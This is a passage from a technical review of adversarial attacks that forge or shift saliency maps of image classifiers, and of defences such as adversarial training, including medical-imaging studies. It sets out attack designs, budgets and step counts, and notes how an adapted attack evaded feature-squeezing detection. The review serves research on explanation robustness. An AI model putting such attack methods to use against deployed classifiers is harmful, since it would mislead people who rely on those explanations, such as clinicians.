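The evidence for coherence is a set of pictures. In one, ViT-B labels the espresso "eggnog" and the map highlights white froth, which suits eggnog. ConViT-B labels the same image "face powder", and the researchers point to the smooth, round surface of the coffee. For a third model, the highlight spreads from the cup into the background, which is harder to call a justification. It is easy to find a reason for a highlight once the wrong label is known. In a stronger test, people would match maps to labels without knowing how the images were made, and the set would include maps from other attacks.

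The only numerical result about the maps is that the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked AttnLRP maps is centred on zero. It covers only models to which the attack had full access, so it doesn't show that false maps transfer to other models along with the wrong labels. Cosines spread around zero include negative values, which are possible only if the maps contain negative scores. For such maps, a cosine of zero means that the attacked map is unrelated to the clean one, while a complete reversal of the scores would give −1.

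Plain PGD might give a similar result. In Zheng and colleagues' illustration, a version of repeated FGSM with momentum, which attacks only the label, produces a scattered and noisy map. That map might also have a low cosine similarity with the clean one, but they report no cosine for this kind of attack. Kurek and colleagues' replication, *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, has no cosine scores and no AttnLRP maps, so it doesn't settle the question. It is still unclear how much of the near-zero similarity comes from A-SAGE's attention and map terms. Running plain PGD on the same images with the same budget would answer this.

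### Moving the map while the label stays the same

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that compares an image with several texts and picks the closest. The map shows how similar each patch of the image is to a given text. Their attack, X-Shift, makes selected patches more similar to a misleading text, such as "ground", while another term in the loss preserves the model's original answer.

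The overlap (IoU) between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. A lower IoU means that the map moved further, so the effect on Flickr30k was small. These values appear to be for the attacker's text, and the map for the model's actual answer may have moved by a different amount.

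X-Shift's map term may contribute less than the paper claims. Babadi and Karimipour measured an IoU of 0.79 with all the loss terms, 0.82 with the map term alone and 0.72 without the map term. A lower IoU means a larger shift, so the map moved furthest when the map term was removed. Babadi and Karimipour state the opposite, apparently because they treat a higher IoU as a larger shift.

The paper also compares X-Shift with plain PGD, using one COCO example for each of two models. The table shows results for untargeted PGD, in which any wrong answer counts as a success.

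| Model | Attack | Budget | IoU of top patches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | PGD | 128/255 | 0.18 | changed |
| ViT-L/14 | X-Shift | 4/255 | 0.23 | kept |
| ViT-B/32 | PGD | 128/255 | 0.06 | changed |
| ViT-B/32 | X-Shift | 4/255 | 0.50 | kept |

According to the abstract, ordinary attacks fail to reproduce the shift in the explanation even with much larger budgets. In these examples, PGD moved the map further than X-Shift, but it also changed the model's answer. PGD had a budget of 128/255, which is half of the colour scale, so the comparison doesn't show what it would do at 4/255.

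Babadi and Karimipour emphasise that X-Shift changed no probability by more than 0.0003. But one-step FGSM changed the answer on the same examples while shifting probabilities by at most about 0.0015. The probabilities of the competing texts must therefore have been very close together, which makes a change of 0.0003 less negligible than it looks.

CLIP's vision transformers compare only the class token's final state with the texts. The patch tokens after the last block therefore have no effect on the prediction, which is also why Grad-CAM's gradient is zero there. If a map uses those tokens, an attack can change the map while preserving the prediction. This is a real gap between map and prediction, unlike the Grad-CAM example with global average pooling.

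The one-step attack in *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) changes the map but keeps the label. It uses only the model's predictions and maps, without PGD or gradients. It blends faint details from a picture of the second most likely class into the original image. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo tested it on plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP (which averages DeepLIFT over several reference images), but not on Grad-CAM or TA.

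Unlike the others in this group, this study includes random noise as a baseline. With a blending weight of 0.03, no colour value changes by more than about 8/255. When the attack used the top fifth of the positive details, it changed DeepLIFT SHAP maps on ViT-B/16 by 88.6% of their original total, compared with 41.1% for noise. On ResNet-18 the figures were much closer, at 49.0% and 41.9%. With only the top 1% of details, noise changed the ResNet-18 maps more than the attack did (15.1% against 11.5%). A large change in a map is therefore weak evidence that an attack is well designed unless the study also tests noise.

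### The designs compared

| Attack | Goal | Access | Budget | Map | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV² | wrong label, same map | gradients | about 8/255 | Grad-CAM | mean absolute difference | 0.07, against 0.22 for plain PGD |
| AdViT | wrong label, same map | gradients, or queries in a second version | about 8/255 | TA and IA-RED² | IoU | above 0.8 with gradients, about 0.8 with queries |
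| A-SAGE | wrong label, changed map | gradients of one model | 16/255 | AttnLRP | cosine similarity | near 0, with no label-only figure |
| X-Shift | same answer, changed map | gradients | 4/255 in the PGD comparison | CLIP's patch and text similarity | IoU of top patches | 0.45 to 0.87 |
| eXIAA | same label, changed map | predictions and maps | blending weight of 0.03 to 0.15 | three gradient-based kinds | change relative to the clean map | 88.6% on ViT-B/16 at one setting, against 41.1% for noise |

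The results in the last column use different scales, so readers can't use them to rank the attacks or the maps. For Grad-CAM, the ADV² test compares the numbers for plain PGD and a joint attack directly. For TA, AdViT shows that an attacker can change the label and keep most of the map, but the size of its advantage over plain PGD is less certain.

### What a normal-looking map can rule out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the map looks normal for 90% of clean images, 30% of images attacked by plain PGD, and 90% of images attacked jointly. Seeing a normal map then cuts the odds of a plain PGD attack, relative to a clean image, to a third of what they were, but leaves the odds of a joint attack unchanged. A normal map is therefore some evidence against an attacker who ignored the map, but not against one who took it into account.

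A second kind of map can help, because an attack that preserves one map often changes another. The table shows how much each ResNet-50 map changed when Zhang and colleagues used ADV² to preserve only one of them.

| Map measured | Attack preserves plain gradients | Attack preserves CAM | Attack preserves MASK | Attack preserves RTS | Plain PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
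| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

An attack that preserved the MASK map moved the CAM map by 0.34, more than plain PGD did. An attack that preserved the CAM map also partly preserved the MASK and RTS maps, which moved about 60% as far as under plain PGD. Abdukhamidov and colleagues trained a detector on pairs of TA and IA-RED² maps, with a success rate of 75%, or 80% when they added the product of the two maps. Neither study tested an attacker who includes both maps in the loss, although Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility.

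Checks that don't use a map can also fail against an attack adapted to them. Feature squeezing with a smoothing filter detected 99% of the ADV² images aimed at RTS. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to this check, the detection rate fell to 3%, and the maps stayed about as close to the clean ones as before.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of RTS to give different maps for clean and attacked images, so that an attack would be visible. In their examples, ADV² could no longer keep the map normal. This defence works for RTS because RTS is itself a trained network. Grad-CAM and TA have no parameters of their own, so using training to make their maps harder for an attacker to control means retraining the classifier. Hahnemann and colleagues tested this approach with attacks on Grad-CAM.

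## Experiments with robust training

Adversarial training, the standard defence against PGD, is designed to protect only the label. Hahnemann and colleagues tested whether it also protects Grad-CAM maps. They compared it with defences designed for explanations under plain PGD, joint attacks on the label and the map, and attacks that change only the map.

### Attacks on an undefended network

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and ResNet20, a small convolutional network. Hahnemann and colleagues trained three copies, each about 92% accurate on clean test images. Every attack had a budget of 8/255. For the joint attacks, a search over settings gave the map term about 99% of the weight in the loss.

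The label loss from ordinary PGD worked badly. The attack maximizes this loss, which grows without limit as the true label becomes less likely, so it can overwhelm the map term. With this loss, the attack turned only 22.6% of the maps into the intended square and left accuracy at 12.7%. When Hahnemann and colleagues instead targeted the most likely wrong class, accuracy fell to zero and 99.3% of the maps became squares.

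Switching to the second label loss also helped an attack designed to preserve the map. Accuracy fell from 62.8% to zero, and the mean squared error between the clean and attacked maps was only 0.001. Testing with only the first loss would have made this network's Grad-CAM maps seem much harder to control than they are.

Plain PGD, which doesn't target the map, changed it by 0.061 on average. The correlation between the clean and attacked maps was 0.68. The paper doesn't state which class the maps explain, so some of this change could arise because the clean and attacked maps explain different classes.

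### When a map counts as forged

Because it is hard to tell from a mean squared error whether a person would see a square, Hahnemann and colleagues asked seven people to judge a sample of maps from an undefended network and a defended one. Each person sorted the maps into those close to the square and those too far from it, and the majority decided. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.73 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). The researchers then chose an error threshold of 0.084, which best reproduced these decisions. The fooling rate is the share of attacked maps with an error below this threshold.

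This threshold is fairly easy for an attack to meet. The clean maps were about 0.17 from the square, so a map can count as forged once the attack has closed roughly half of that distance. In one of the paper's examples, a map with an error of 0.08 had a correlation of only 0.55 with the square. A fooling rate close to zero is therefore good evidence that the attack failed to draw a square, although the map may have changed in other ways.

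Forging a map also took far more steps than changing a label. Accuracy levelled off early, but the map took at least 200 steps to get as close to the square as it could. This is probably because the label changes as soon as any wrong class has the highest score, whereas the map must approach the square in every part of the grid. The best step size was also small, about 0.001 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, so a colour value needed about 31 steps to reach the edge of its permitted range. Hahnemann and colleagues used 200 steps in training and 500 in the final tests. The ten-step attacks common in tests of classifiers could make maps look much safer than they are.

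### Ordinary training against special defences

Hahnemann and colleagues tested three ordinary kinds of adversarial training. PGD training uses attacked images with their correct labels. TRADES trains on clean images and penalises any difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked versions. MART is similar but puts more weight on images that are hard for the network to classify.

They also gave each method an explanation-aware version. For PGD training, the new loss is

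$$\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x'), y) + \lambda\, d\big(h_\theta(x'),\, h_{\theta_0}(x)\big)$$

where CE is the usual label loss, $h$ is the Grad-CAM map, $d$ is the mean squared error and $\theta_0$ is the original network. The second term pulls the map of the attacked image towards the map that the original network gave for the clean image.

The comparison included three older defences, RAR, CRC and ATEX. RAR also penalises changes in the map, but it compares only maps from the network being trained, so the network could avoid the penalty by producing the same map for every image. CRC uses random changes to the image instead of attacks, and ATEX uses changes at right angles to the gradient.

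The table gives the results for the two attacks that aim for a square. The researchers trained the explanation-aware versions and RAR separately against each attack, so each of these defenses has two clean accuracies. They also tuned each attack again for each defended network, which is a stricter test than reusing the attack images made for the undefended network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, label kept | Clean accuracy (dual) | Accuracy under dual attack | Fooling rate, dual attack |
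|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 99.8% | 91.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| PGD training | 76.1% | 0.3% | 76.1% | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 79.8% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 74.6% | 38.0% | 0.1% |
| Explanation-aware PGD training | 71.0% | 99.9% | 77.8% | 26.0% | 0.5% |
| Explanation-aware TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 81.4% | 29.2% | 0.0% |
| Explanation-aware MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 80.4% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
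| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 82.1% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 87.8% | 3.7% | 22.2% |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 1.3% | 31.1% |

Ordinary adversarial training reduced the fooling rate of the prediction-preserving attack from 99.8% to between 0.1% and 0.3%, which the researchers round to 0%. It also protected the map when the attacker had no target map and tried only to change the original as much as possible. The label-preserving version of this attack changed the undefended network's maps by 0.329 and those of the three networks with ordinary adversarial training by 0.017 to 0.023. A change in predicted class can't explain this difference, because these attacks push the prediction towards the true label.

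Explanation-aware PGD training in the third column may have failed because its attack preserves the true label. The resulting images are easy to classify, so the label loss does little to make the network resist attacks. That leaves only the map term, and the researchers found no good settings for it. When they trained the same method on images from plain PGD instead, the fooling rate of the prediction-preserving attack fell to 0.2%, far lower than when they trained on that attack itself.

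Explanation-aware TRADES is an exception to the paper's conclusion that the extra effort brings little or no benefit. It stopped the prediction-preserving attack and kept clean accuracy at 88.1%, compared with 79.8% for ordinary TRADES. But it protected the label poorly, with only 3.0% accuracy under the dual attack. It might suit a developer who worries about forged maps but not wrong labels.

The protection did not depend much on the attacker's target map. Hahnemann and colleagues trained the explanation-aware versions and RAR against maps that highlight the left half of the image and tested them against maps that highlight the right half, and vice versa. No fooling rate exceeded 1%.

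A stable map doesn't always help the user, however. The explanation-preserving attack still reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy from 76.1% to 35.0%, while the maps changed by only 0.017 and had a correlation of 0.88 with the clean ones. Adversarial training made this attack less successful at changing labels, but when the attack succeeded, the map showed little sign of it.

### Costs and limits

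The ordinary methods lost 12 to 17 percentage points of clean accuracy. One pass through the training images took 91 to 96 seconds with these methods and 589 to 607 seconds with the explanation-aware versions, about six times as long. The explanation-aware attacks need more steps, and each step must compute the Grad-CAM map and its gradient.

Computing time also limited the study. The whole evaluation took about 16,320 hours on A100 GPUs, even with 32-by-32-pixel images, one small architecture and one explanation method. Hahnemann and colleagues expect the findings to hold for larger networks and images but did not test this. A photograph at the usual ImageNet size has 49 times as many colour values, which gives an attacker many more ways to change the map.

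The paper's figures for plain PGD may also be too favourable. The PGD-trained network kept 45.5% accuracy under plain PGD but only 35.0% under the explanation-preserving attack, even though that attack has to preserve the map as well as change the label. Plain PGD must therefore have been the weaker attack on labels, perhaps because it took fewer steps. The paper gives seven steps for plain PGD in training and no separate number for testing.

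### Why protecting the label might protect the map

Hahnemann and colleagues write that the reasons for their main result remain unclear. The formula for networks with global average pooling, such as ResNet20, suggests a partial explanation. In these networks, the logit is a constant plus the average of the class's map, so if small changes to the input barely affect the logits, they also barely affect the maps' averages. But an attacker can still draw a square by moving brightness from one part of the map to another without changing the average, and the formula doesn't imply that ordinary adversarial training prevents this. The training may also have made the feature maps themselves steadier, but the researchers did not measure them separately.

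Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, provide a more precise account for plain gradient maps. Earlier researchers had noticed that these maps become sparse after adversarial training, with a few strong pixels and many near zero. The argument starts from the most that a small attack can change a logit $y$. If each colour value may move by at most $\epsilon$, the attacker moves each one in the direction of its gradient's sign, and the logit changes by about

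$$\epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

To resist PGD attacks that limit the change to each input value, a network must keep the sum of the absolute values of its logit's input gradient small. Among gradients of the same Euclidean length, sparse ones have smaller sums than spread-out ones. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, but their sums are 7 and 5. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 per value could change the logit by 0.7 in the first case and by 0.5 in the second.

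Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this idea for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They add two penalties to the training loss, one for the change that an attack can cause and one for large weights (weight decay). They then let the numbers of training images and hidden units grow while both penalties shrink at matching rates. In the limit, training selects, from among the most accurate classifiers, one that has the smallest total of the average sum of absolute gradients and a measure of the network's complexity.

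The theorem covers only shallow networks and a close relative of adversarial training, so Lunk and colleagues also examined a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. Networks trained with larger attack budgets had smaller gradient sums and sparser gradients. The first sparsity measure, the number of gradient values below a fixed threshold, would also rise if every value shrank by the same factor. Hoyer sparsity, which depends only on the relative sizes of the values, showed the same trend. It did not rise with more weight decay, or with training on attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change instead of the change to each colour value. This supports the explanation, because the sum of absolute gradients arises from the limit on each colour value.

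Lunk and colleagues' result shows how a defence can change a map without using it, by changing what the network responds to. However, they didn't study Grad-CAM or attacks on maps, and a sparse pixel gradient doesn't imply a stable Grad-CAM map.

### Lower curvature without attacked images

Mehrpanah and colleagues tried to obtain stable maps by using a larger learning rate instead of adversarial training. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each training step. If the loss depends on a single weight $\theta$ as $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, each step of gradient descent multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta h$. When $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the weight overshoots zero by more each time and training diverges. Training with a large learning rate can therefore settle only where the curvature is low. The limit on $h$ is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 4 for a rate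 of 0.5.

This limit concerns the weights, whereas the stability of a gradient map depends on curvature with respect to the image. The two are related because the first layer multiplies the weights by the image, so a network that responds weakly to changes in its weights tends to respond weakly to changes in the image too. Combining the two steps gives approximately

$$\text{curvature with respect to the image} \lesssim \frac{2}{\eta\, c}$$

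where $c$ compares the strength of the signals inside the network with their sensitivity to the image. The result assumes that training has almost converged and that $c$ does not fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked the second assumption only on a small network for MNIST digits.

The main test used a ResNet50 trained on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The attack was designed to change the map's proportions as much as possible, with a weak penalty for changing the log-probabilities. The distance between the clean and attacked maps, each scaled to length 1, is 0 if their proportions are identical. With the larger learning rate, this distance fell from 0.61 to 0.10 for plain gradients and from 0.22 to 0.05 for Grad-CAM. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83%.

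The Grad-CAM maps were stable to begin with, since a distance of 0.22 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.98. The attack was also much weaker than usual PGD. It limited the Euclidean length of the change to 1, in units where colour values have a standard deviation of 1, whereas a change of 8/255 in every colour value would have a length of roughly 50. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the results of Hahnemann and colleagues, who could control the undefended maps almost completely.

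Two other results weaken the case for large learning rates. Random changes to the image moved the Grad-CAM maps of the ordinary network by 0.01 and those of the network with the larger learning rate by 0.05. For plain gradients, random changes moved the second network's maps by 0.15, while the attack moved them by 0.10. A worst-case attack should move the maps at least as much as random changes of the same size, so either the random changes were larger or the attack did not find the worst case.

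Mehrpanah and colleagues also compared their method with adversarial training, which lowered the Grad-CAM distance only to 0.15. But the training budget for ResNet50 was 0.0001, at most about one three-hundredth of 8/255, so the comparison doesn't show how a large learning rate would perform against the kind of adversarial training in Hahnemann and colleagues' study.

### Attention maps respond differently

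For maps made from attention weights, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a larger learning rate often made matters worse. Their explanation uses entropy, which measures how evenly a token spreads its attention. For weights $a_j$ it is

$$-\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$$

Attention entropy is zero if one token receives all the attention and about 5.28 if 197 tokens receive equal shares. If a layer's entropy can't fall below a high minimum, every possible attention pattern is nearly even, so even the best attack can't move the attention weights far. Lowering the minimum allows more concentrated patterns without ruling any out, so the largest possible change can't shrink. Large learning rates tend to produce larger query and key weights, which permit more concentrated attention.

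The argument bounds the worst case but can't be used to predict the effect of a particular attack. It also implies that the most stable attention map is a uniform one, which would give a user no information.

Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax in ViT-B/16 with kernelised attention to test whether softmax causes the problem. Kernelised attention applies a fixed function to the queries and keys and uses their products without dividing by a total, so a row of weights doesn't have to sum to one. The table shows the distance between clean and attacked maps on Imagenette. A smaller distance means the maps are more stable.

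| Map | Softmax, ordinary rate | Softmax, larger rate | Kernelised, ordinary rate | Kernelised, larger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Attention rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

For rollout, the larger learning rate nearly tripled the distance with softmax attention but reduced it from 0.29 to 0.17 with kernelised attention. This fits the theory, but the ordinary softmax model was still more stable than either kernelised model.

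The last row matters most for TA. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite Chefer, Gur and Wolf's first paper for this method, although their short description mentions only attention and gradients, which fits the simpler version better. The larger learning rate hardly changed the maps with softmax. With kernelised attention, it helped rollout but made the gradient-weighted maps far less stable, increasing the distance from 0.73 to 1.01 (a cosine similarity of about 0.49).

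Kernelised attention also has practical drawbacks. It helped rollout only with one function, GELU, and a developer can't reuse the weights of an existing softmax transformer. Mehrpanah and colleagues present kernelised attention as a test of their explanation, not a finished defence.

### Adding the map to the training loss

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, want the map to be meaningful as well as stable. Besides the usual label loss, their method has three parts:

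- a penalty for differences between the predictions and the Grad-CAM maps of the clean and PGD-attacked images;
- a penalty for differences between the Grad-CAM map and a guide picture of where the evidence should be;
- a penalty that encourages compact maps and consistent results for blends of two images from the same class.

The guide picture is a greyscale copy of the photograph. It needs no human labelling, but brighter areas count as more important. For a black dog on snow, it would direct the network to the snow.

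Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on eight sets of photographs and attacked it with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.02, about 5/255. On one set, LabelMe, their method's accuracy under attack was 55.7%, compared with 4.2% for ordinary training and 7.3% for the best competing method. Accuracy on unattacked images did not fall. They did not compare their method with ordinary PGD training at the same budget, which could have produced much of this gain.

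Removing the grey guide hardly affected robustness. Without it, accuracy under attack was higher on five of the eight sets, equal on one and lower on two. Chen and colleagues argue that the guide improves the explanations, which they test by hiding the highlighted region or by keeping only that region. The guide improved the score for hiding the region on four sets and the score for keeping it on only two. They did not test removing only the penalty for changes in the map, so its separate contribution is unknown.

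The paper's evidence that the maps resist PGD consists of three photographs of dogs. In these, the map stays on the dog after the attack, while the maps of three other networks scatter. The paper gives no score for map stability across the test images. Ganz and Elad's *CLIPAG* (2023) earlier presented the same kind of evidence, a visual comparison of Grad-CAM maps for CLIP under PGD.

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that steadier explanation maps lead to steadier predictions. The key step treats the map as the gradient with respect to the image, and the claim is reasonable for maps of that kind. But their experiments mainly use Grad-CAM, which can stay the same while the pixel gradient changes, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to Grad-CAM.

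In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) fine-tuned models so that their relevance maps gave less relevance to the background and more to the object. They report better accuracy on images that differ in kind from the training images, but this result doesn't measure robustness to PGD or show whether an attacker could still change the relevance maps.

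### A steadier map or a different network

These training methods change the network but keep the formula for the map, so the same formula gives different results. Hahnemann and colleagues compared the maps that the original and retrained networks gave for the same clean image. After ordinary adversarial training, the maps differed by 0.036 to 0.047, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.78. Prediction-preserving attacks on the retrained networks then changed the maps by only 0.013 to 0.023, about half as much as the training had changed the clean maps.

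Some of that difference may not come from learning to resist attacks. Further training on clean images might also have changed the maps, and the study has no control networks trained that way. The retrained networks also classify fewer images correctly, so if the maps explain the predicted class, some of the comparisons are between maps for different labels.

A map can change after adversarial training and still be correct. If the training makes a network ignore faint patterns in the background, its map should stop highlighting them. Lunk and colleagues' theory describes this kind of change for plain gradients, where the map becomes sparse because the network responds to fewer pixels. But Hahnemann and colleagues did not test faithfulness, and a map can be stable and tidy without being faithful. When a method includes the map in the loss, the network could learn to produce an acceptable map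 while still relying on other evidence.

Other defences don't change the network's weights. β-smoothing changes how the map is computed, and denoised diffusion smoothing cleans the image first. They have their own problems, but a developer can apply them to a network that is already in use. With robust training, the developer must replace the network and accept any loss of accuracy, which may be worthwhile before deployment. But an auditor who wants to know why an existing network mislabelled an image can't find out from the map of a retrained network that labels it correctly.

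## Medical-image studies and human judgements

Doctors can often mark where in a medical image the evidence for a diagnosis should be. A wrong map can also do more harm in medicine, for instance if it guides a biopsy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Genoa, tested how easily such maps change.

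### Ten methods under noise and attack

Repetto and colleagues used images of skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. They trained four convolutional networks (ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG16 and ConvNeXt) and four transformers (ViT, DeiT, PiT and MedViT) on each dataset. They tested eight explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, on the convolutional networks. They tested two on the transformers, AttnLRP and Grad-CAM++ combined with LibraGrad. LibraGrad adjusts a transformer's backward pass so that gradient methods work better on it. They did not test TA.

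Their attack changes the map but keeps the label. X-Shift has the same aim, which Babadi and Karimipour illustrate with a pneumonia case. The attack lowers the average score of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map, while a small second term in its objective keeps the prediction the same. The researchers limited each pixel change to 2/255, a quarter of the common 8/255, and ran 100 steps on 100 images per method. For natural noise, they reduced the contrast, compressed the images as JPEG files or added speckle noise.

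Besides SSIM and Euclidean distance, they used a new measure called agreement. Each map is first averaged over 3×3-pixel windows and rescaled to sum to 1. Agreement is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two resulting maps, which measures how far they are from their average. Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0.

The table shows the results for skin lesions on ResNet50 and ViT.

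| Network and method | Agreement: attack | Contrast | JPEG | SSIM: attack | Contrast | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| ResNet50, Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| ResNet50, SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| ResNet50, plain gradients | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| ViT, AttnLRP | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
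| ViT, LibraGrad | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

The attack changed the Grad-CAM map more than JPEG compression did, although compression reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 91% to 77% and the attack changed no labels. Across the four convolutional networks and three image sets, Grad-CAM's agreement under attack ranged from 0.35 to 0.64. The effect varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 0.21 for ResNet50 on skin lesions.

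The methods rank differently depending on the disturbance. Ranked by agreement on ResNet50, Grad-CAM came seventh of eight under attack but second under reduced contrast. Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the most robust method under attack, while Grad-CAM++ is best at keeping highlighted regions in place under natural noise.

### What the rankings measure

SmoothGrad's scores hardly depend on what was done to the image. On ResNet50, its agreement is 0.77 or 0.78 in all three columns, and its SSIM is 0.61 or 0.62. SmoothGrad adds random noise, so two runs on the same untouched image can also give different maps. Most of the measured change may come from this randomness. Comparing two runs on each clean image would show whether it does, but the paper doesn't include this test.

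The attack may also have been too weak against some methods. In a ReLU network, plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps of a logit give an attacker no usable gradient unless the attacker replaces ReLU with a smooth function, and Repetto and colleagues don't describe doing this. Grad-CAM does give the attacker a usable gradient, so it could look more fragile simply because it is easier to attack.

The results for ConvNeXt, which uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, support this explanation. For the three ReLU networks, the agreement of plain gradient maps under attack was within 0.02 of that under JPEG compression on both skin lesions and chest X-rays. For ConvNeXt, it was 0.49 under attack on both image types, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 under compression.

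The measures are also biased towards some methods. Agreement is inflated for maps that spread their scores widely. In the earlier four-patch example, where the attack reversed the order of importance, agreement would still be 0.76 without averaging over windows. Plain gradient maps spread their scores widely, which may be why their agreement is 0.75 but their SSIM is only 0.29. Euclidean distance has the opposite bias, since it is larger for methods that highlight whole regions strongly. Under JPEG compression, the distance was 25.9 for Grad-CAM++ and 9.6 for SmoothGrad, although Grad-CAM++ had the better agreement and SSIM.

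For transformers, AttnLRP scored higher than LibraGrad on agreement under attack in 11 of 12 combinations of network and image set, but LibraGrad scored higher under natural noise on skin lesions in all 12 combinations of network and noise. On SSIM, AttnLRP scored higher in every comparison under attack and in 9 of the 12 under noise.

The AttnLRP map on ViT changed less under attack than under JPEG compression. This doesn't show that attacks are harmless, because compression may have altered the images by more than the attack's limit of 2/255, and it also lowered ViT's accuracy from 93% to 80%. Zheng and colleagues' A-SAGE attack, which had a perturbation budget eight times as large and could change the label, disturbed AttnLRP maps far more.

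### Comparing maps with marked fractures

A stable map can still highlight the wrong part of an X-ray. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* describes a comparison of seven kinds of saliency map with radiologists. Even without an attack, every kind was worse than the radiologists at identifying ten common conditions on chest X-rays.

*Secure Diagnostics* (2025) examines whether robust models produce more useful maps of bone fractures. The researchers tested the models using ten-step PGD with perturbations of up to 4/255 and compared explanation maps with fractures marked on 69 X-rays. They did not use Grad-CAM. In the abstract, they write that their findings "prove" that robust models give explanations closer to clinically meaningful areas.

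That word is too strong for this design, because the standard and robust models come from different earlier papers and may differ in more than their robustness. A fair test would train the same network twice on the same images, once with attacks and once without. The sample of 69 images is also small. If their overlap scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the average would have a margin of error of about 0.06.

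It is also unclear who marked the regions. The abstract mentions one orthopaedic surgeon, the introduction a radiologist and the evaluation two surgeons. If only one expert did, there is no way to tell how much a second would have disagreed. Suppose one surgeon marks a square of 20 by 20 pixels around a fracture and another marks 30 by 30 around the same centre. A map that matched the first square exactly would have an IoU of only 0.44 with the second.

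Even if everyone agreed on the fracture outlines, they wouldn't show whether the model uses the fracture. If the model relied partly on swelling in the surrounding tissue, a faithful map would highlight the swelling and score lower against the outlines.

### Radiologists' ratings

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, come closer to a fair test. They trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, in three ways and asked six radiologists to rate the resulting maps for 100 images each from chest X-rays, knee MRI scans and CT scans of lung tumours. The scale ran from 0, for a map with no connection to the disease, to 5, for a map that pointed to it clearly.

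The first network had ordinary training and the second had ordinary adversarial training. Each had a single set of batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network according to their average and spread. The third network had separate sets for clean and attacked images, which kept its diagnostic performance on clean images about equal to the first network's.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, two sets of layers |
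|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

A control experiment suggests that training on attacks, rather than on altered images in general, improved the ratings. One radiologist rated 100 X-ray maps from networks trained with random noise, giving averages of 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 after adversarial training. But even the best maps in the table scored below 3, the rating for a definite but partial connection.

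The radiologists rated maps of unattacked images, so their ratings don't show whether the maps survive PGD. A hospital also wouldn't know whether an incoming image had been attacked, so it wouldn't know which of the two sets of layers to use. The maps show the gradient of the loss, which requires a label. If the researchers used the correct diagnosis as the label, they had information that a doctor in a clinic would lack.

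### Smoothing the feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues, in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tried to keep the tidy maps of adversarial training while repairing the loss of output stability described earlier. They added a smoothing block after the network's first convolutional or residual block. For a set of feature maps $A$, it computes

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(G(A))$$

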